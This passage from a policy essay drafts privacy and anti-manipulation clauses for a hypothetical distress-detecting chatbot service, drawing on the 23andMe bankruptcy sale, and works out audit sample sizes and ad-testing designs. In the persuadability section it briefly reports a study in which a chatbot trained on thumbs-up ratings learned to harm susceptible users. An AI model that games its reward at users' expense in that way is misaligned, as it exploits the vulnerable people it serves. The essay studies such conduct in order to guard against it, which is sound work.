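Neil Richards, the privacy ombudsman in the case, had recommended asking for consent even if the law did not require it. Walsh thought this would backfire because the parties could instead have reorganised 23andMe so that TTAM owned it directly, which would have needed no consent. That would have cost perhaps $20 million and removed the extra privacy protections TTAM had offered.

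Those protections were substantial. White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* lists a permanent right to delete accounts, outside audits with confidential summaries for state regulators, and a ban on reselling the genetic data in a later bankruptcy or takeover unless the recipient is a qualified American entity that adopts TTAM's privacy policies. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) credits the states' objections for many of the conditions. California kept fighting the sale but dropped its appeal that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025).

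About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts during the case. Deletion could not help customers who had died, lost their passwords or ignored the emails.

The sale was also an unusually easy test, because the founder bought back her own company and kept its staff and policies. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) warn in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* that more sales of genetic data will follow. TTAM, now called the 23andMe Research Institute, has set up the privacy board it promised, but its role is advisory (23andMe Research Institute, 2025). One of its three members, Fred Cate, had written a report for 23andMe arguing that the sale did not need customers' consent.

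Pellow's requirement that a buyer accept the limit resembles 23andMe's promise to users that its privacy statement would still apply after a bankruptcy sale, which the FTC pointed out in a letter. But a buyer who accepts a policy can usually rewrite it. Lucy Porter, a privacy lawyer quoted in Law360's *23AndMe's Ch. 11 Sale Hinges On Patchwork Of Privacy Laws*, said that only certain state laws would prevent this. 23andMe had updated its privacy statement 22 times since 2007, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025).

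Money claims are also worth little against a bankrupt company. Forty-two government claimants sought at least $100 billion, surely an opening figure, over a 2023 data breach at 23andMe and agreed to accept $18 million (Plan Administration Trust, 2026). California settled separately for $6 million, subject to court approval (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026). Users with a $1,000 claim against a bankrupt Pellow could likewise expect to compete with other creditors for payment.

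A better sale clause for Pellow would read:

> Before anyone takes control of Pellow, whether by buying its data, its shares or its debts, Pellow deletes every flag and emergency case that no law requires it to keep. The distress detector passes to the new owner only if that owner signs this limit with the charity. Otherwise Pellow destroys the detector. The new owner may not loosen the limit for two years.

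This version covers changes of ownership as well as transfers of data. It also applies to ordinary takeovers, which matters because Loeb & Loeb note that 23andMe would have avoided the whole proceeding if it had sold itself a year earlier. A clause that applied only in bankruptcy would also be legally weaker, since American bankruptcy law overrides some terms that take property from a company because it is insolvent.

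Even the better clause might not fully survive a bankruptcy. Walsh read the bankruptcy code as sometimes letting a company sell data in violation of its own privacy policy, if an ombudsman reports and the court approves. Creditors would probably fight the destruction of a valuable detector, though they would have little reason to contest flags that last a day at most.

### A clause for persuadability

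Pellow can define a distress flag and delete it, but it might never store an estimate of how easily a user can be persuaded. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, describes systems that judge how to influence a user during a conversation, act on that judgement and then discard it. Kopp argues that an advertising system that learns which people respond to which approach is assessing their susceptibility, whatever the system's owner calls this.

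The clause therefore has to cover what Pellow trains its systems to achieve:

> Pellow does not score how easily users can be persuaded, even momentarily. It does not train its chatbot, or choose among draft replies, to increase sales, clicks or time spent in conversation, or to change users' opinions. Its advertising system may learn which advertisements suit which topics, but not which users respond to them. Before releasing a new version, Pellow tests whether that version treats gullible or dependent users differently from others.

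An auditor can check most of this by reading the list of signals Pellow uses to reward its models in training and to rank draft replies. If "user bought the upgrade" is on the list, Pellow has broken the clause, even if no one can find a persuadability score.

Rewards that look harmless are harder to deal with. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to harm susceptible users when its only reward was thumbs-up ratings, and Pellow could hardly give up ratings altogether. The clause therefore requires a behavioural test. Testers would invent pairs of users who make the same request, except that one also mentions having no one else to talk to. They would then compare how often the chatbot encourages each user to buy something or keep chatting.

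The clause also stops Pellow from training the chatbot to keep users talking, even for their own good. It still lets Pellow test which wording of the helpline offer leads more people to call, because helpline calls are not on the forbidden list. Such testing is meant to persuade people in distress. It seems justified, but Pellow should publish the wordings it tries.

### Auditing the access log

Suppose Pellow's reviewers opened flags 50,000 times last year. The auditor picks 300 of these openings at random, checks each against the conversation and finds no improper use.

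If a share r of all openings were improper, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − r)ⁿ. With n = 300, that chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of openings were improper. This is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n when a sample contains no bad cases.

For Pellow, 1% would be 500 improper openings. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 50 openings, would take a clean sample of 3,000. Both figures hold only if the auditor recognises every improper opening in the sample. With a clean sample of 300, an auditor who would miss half of them can only lower the limit to 2%.

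Random sampling is also a poor way to catch rare abuse. If a reviewer looked up a former partner five times, a sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of including any of those openings. The auditor should separately check every opening that did not follow an alert, and every query that returned more than a handful of flags, since one such query could copy the whole table.

### Auditing the advertisements

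The log cannot reveal an advertising system that works out distress for itself. To find one, the auditor has to behave like a user.

Each test account first has a conversation about losing a job, either calmly or in obvious distress. The next day, every account has the same conversation about buying a mattress, and the auditor records whether an advertisement appears. Pellow should have deleted the flag by then, so the two groups should see advertisements equally often. The mattress conversation is the same for both groups, so its content can't explain a difference in how often they see advertisements.

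Suppose the calm accounts see an advertisement 10% of the time, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 13% among the distressed ones. The number of conversations needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.13. A 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, gives z₁ = 1.96. Power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, gives z₂ = 0.84. The result is 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 conversations per group.

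Practical complications increase this number:

| Test | Conversations per group |
| --- | --- |
| Advertisements rise from 10% to 13% | 1,770 |
| The same, with ten conversations per account | 2,570 |
| The same as the first row, with 6% of results mislabelled | 3,040 |
| Loan advertisements rise from 1% to 1.5% | 7,740 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.05 between conversations on the same account. This design needs more conversations but only 257 accounts per group instead of 1,770, so it may well be cheaper. The last row matters because Pellow could show both groups the same number of advertisements but show the distressed group more for loans and fewer for kettles. The auditor should choose a few such categories in advance, since testing dozens would produce false alarms.

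Published audits show that this kind of work is feasible. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, tested whether five popular chatbots acted on signs that a user was a child. They wrote prompts that stated or hinted at an age, with spelling to match, then ran 1,050 automated experiments through the chatbots' ordinary websites in 86 hours. The chatbots estimated age correctly 93% to 99% of the time when the prompts revealed it directly. None blocked a child, although all five companies' policies barred or restricted under-13s.

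Like Figueira and colleagues, Pellow's auditor could test what a chatbot recognises separately from what it does about it. At their pace of about five minutes per experiment, the first test in the table would take roughly 580 hours, counting both days' conversations, or about six days on four computers. Figueira and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 to label the chatbots' replies, with 94% accuracy. A 6% error rate is tolerable when no chatbot blocks anyone, but it would obscure a three-point difference, as the third row shows. Pellow's auditor should instead record advertisements directly from the page.

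*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, compared the advertisements shown to six invented users of different ages and interests, counting undisclosed advertising as well as formal advertisements. In a chatbot, undisclosed advertising might be a product recommendation in the middle of a reply, so Pellow's auditor should count those too. With only six accounts, one unusual account can skew the result.

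Pellow will have to let the auditor open hundreds of accounts without knowing which ones they are. If Pellow knew, it could treat them better than its real users' accounts.

### Where the draft gives way

If Pellow's revenue fell short, the inference clause would probably come under pressure first. Competitors would be making money from chats, since Kopp found that seven of nine large companies were confirmed or likely to be putting advertisements in AI chats or using chats to target them elsewhere. An engineer could weaken the clause by raising the detector's threshold, which the draft doesn't mention, without anyone proposing to sell things to desperate people. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 65,000 people in every million. If a higher threshold reduced that to 30,000, Pellow could show advertisements to another 35,000 people, some of them in crisis, without changing the limit's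 wording. The draft should therefore require the detector to recognise a fixed share of the auditor's test conversations, such as 80%.

A police order would put the most pressure on the deletion clause. From past conversations, police could obtain emergency cases less than 30 days old and any chats the user had saved, but the other flags would have been deleted. They could then ask a court to make Pellow stop deleting, as the newspaper publishers did with OpenAI. The draft permits disclosure under an order Pellow cannot refuse, so complying would not break Pellow's promise. Pellow can reduce the damage by building its systems so that it can suspend deletion for one account rather than for everyone.

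After a sale, the new owner would try to loosen the limit through the amendment clause. Under the first draft, the owner could accept the limit in full and announce a looser one the next day, provided the charity agreed. The charity might well agree to avoid losing Pellow's referrals. The two-year freeze in the revised sale clause delays this, and the rule that looser terms cover only new conversations protects what people have already typed.

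A public tragedy would widen the emergency exception. If a Pellow user killed someone after reviewers had decided not to call the police, ministers and bereaved families would demand a lower threshold for reporting, as happened to OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A 90-day notice period would look indefensible, and Pellow would probably ignore it. A better plan would be a temporary rule that the board can adopt in a day, publish immediately and apply only to new conversations. The rule would lapse after 120 days unless the board had by then adopted it through the ordinary procedure, which requires 90 days' notice. Pellow could then respond to a real failure without permanently adopting a rule written in a crisis.

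### Alternatives to the draft

Pellow could avoid most of these problems by not detecting distress at all. But in the earlier example, it would then offer no help to the 16,000 people in crisis whom the classifier correctly flagged. It may also be illegal. Connecticut has required chatbot operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts since 1 October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that enacted laws on companion chatbots in the first half of the year. A ban on detecting distress makes more sense for services in which people rarely confide, such as a recipe assistant or an airline's booking bot.

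A duty of loyalty would replace much of the list with a general obligation. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that the law should treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries" because people depend on them and are vulnerable to them. Like doctors and lawyers, these companies would owe their users loyalty, confidentiality and care. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) restates the theory.

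Such a duty could cover conduct that no drafter had foreseen. Raising the detector's threshold to sell more ads would comply with the wording of Pellow's first draft but would surely be disloyal. So would training a chatbot to exploit gullible users.

Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, are the idea's best-known critics. In a passage quoted in Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they argue that it would solve at most a small part of the problem, and even then only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders or the foundations of fiduciary law. The conflict with shareholders seems manageable, because companies already obey many laws that reduce their profits. But if selling advertisements is acceptable and exploiting distress is not, someone still has to decide where the line is.

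Walsh faced this problem in the 23andMe case. Richards had recommended barring the buyer from using customers' data against their best interests. Walsh thought this would protect customers well but declined to impose it. He asked who would decide what the duty required, who could sue and which tribunal would hear disputes. A legislature could settle all three questions, but Pellow can settle them only partly, by letting the charity take disputes to an agreed arbitrator. The duty would work best alongside the list of uses, because an engineer can check a planned use against a list before writing code but can't easily check it against a duty of loyalty.

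Pellow could also give its flags to an outside custodian that would answer only permitted questions. But the flags last a day at most, so this would mainly create another copy for someone to steal or demand, and Pellow would still hold the conversations. A custodian would be more useful for the access log and the records of emergency cases, which are kept longer and which Pellow might be tempted to alter after a scandal.

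Licensing would go further by requiring Pellow to get a regulator's permission to detect distress. Small services might stop offering help because they couldn't afford the paperwork, and a regulator with few staff might approve every application. But if the licence lapsed whenever the company changed owners, a buyer would have to satisfy the regulator before switching the detector back on, even if the deal transferred no records. Neither Pellow's contract nor the state genetic-privacy laws could reliably ensure this.
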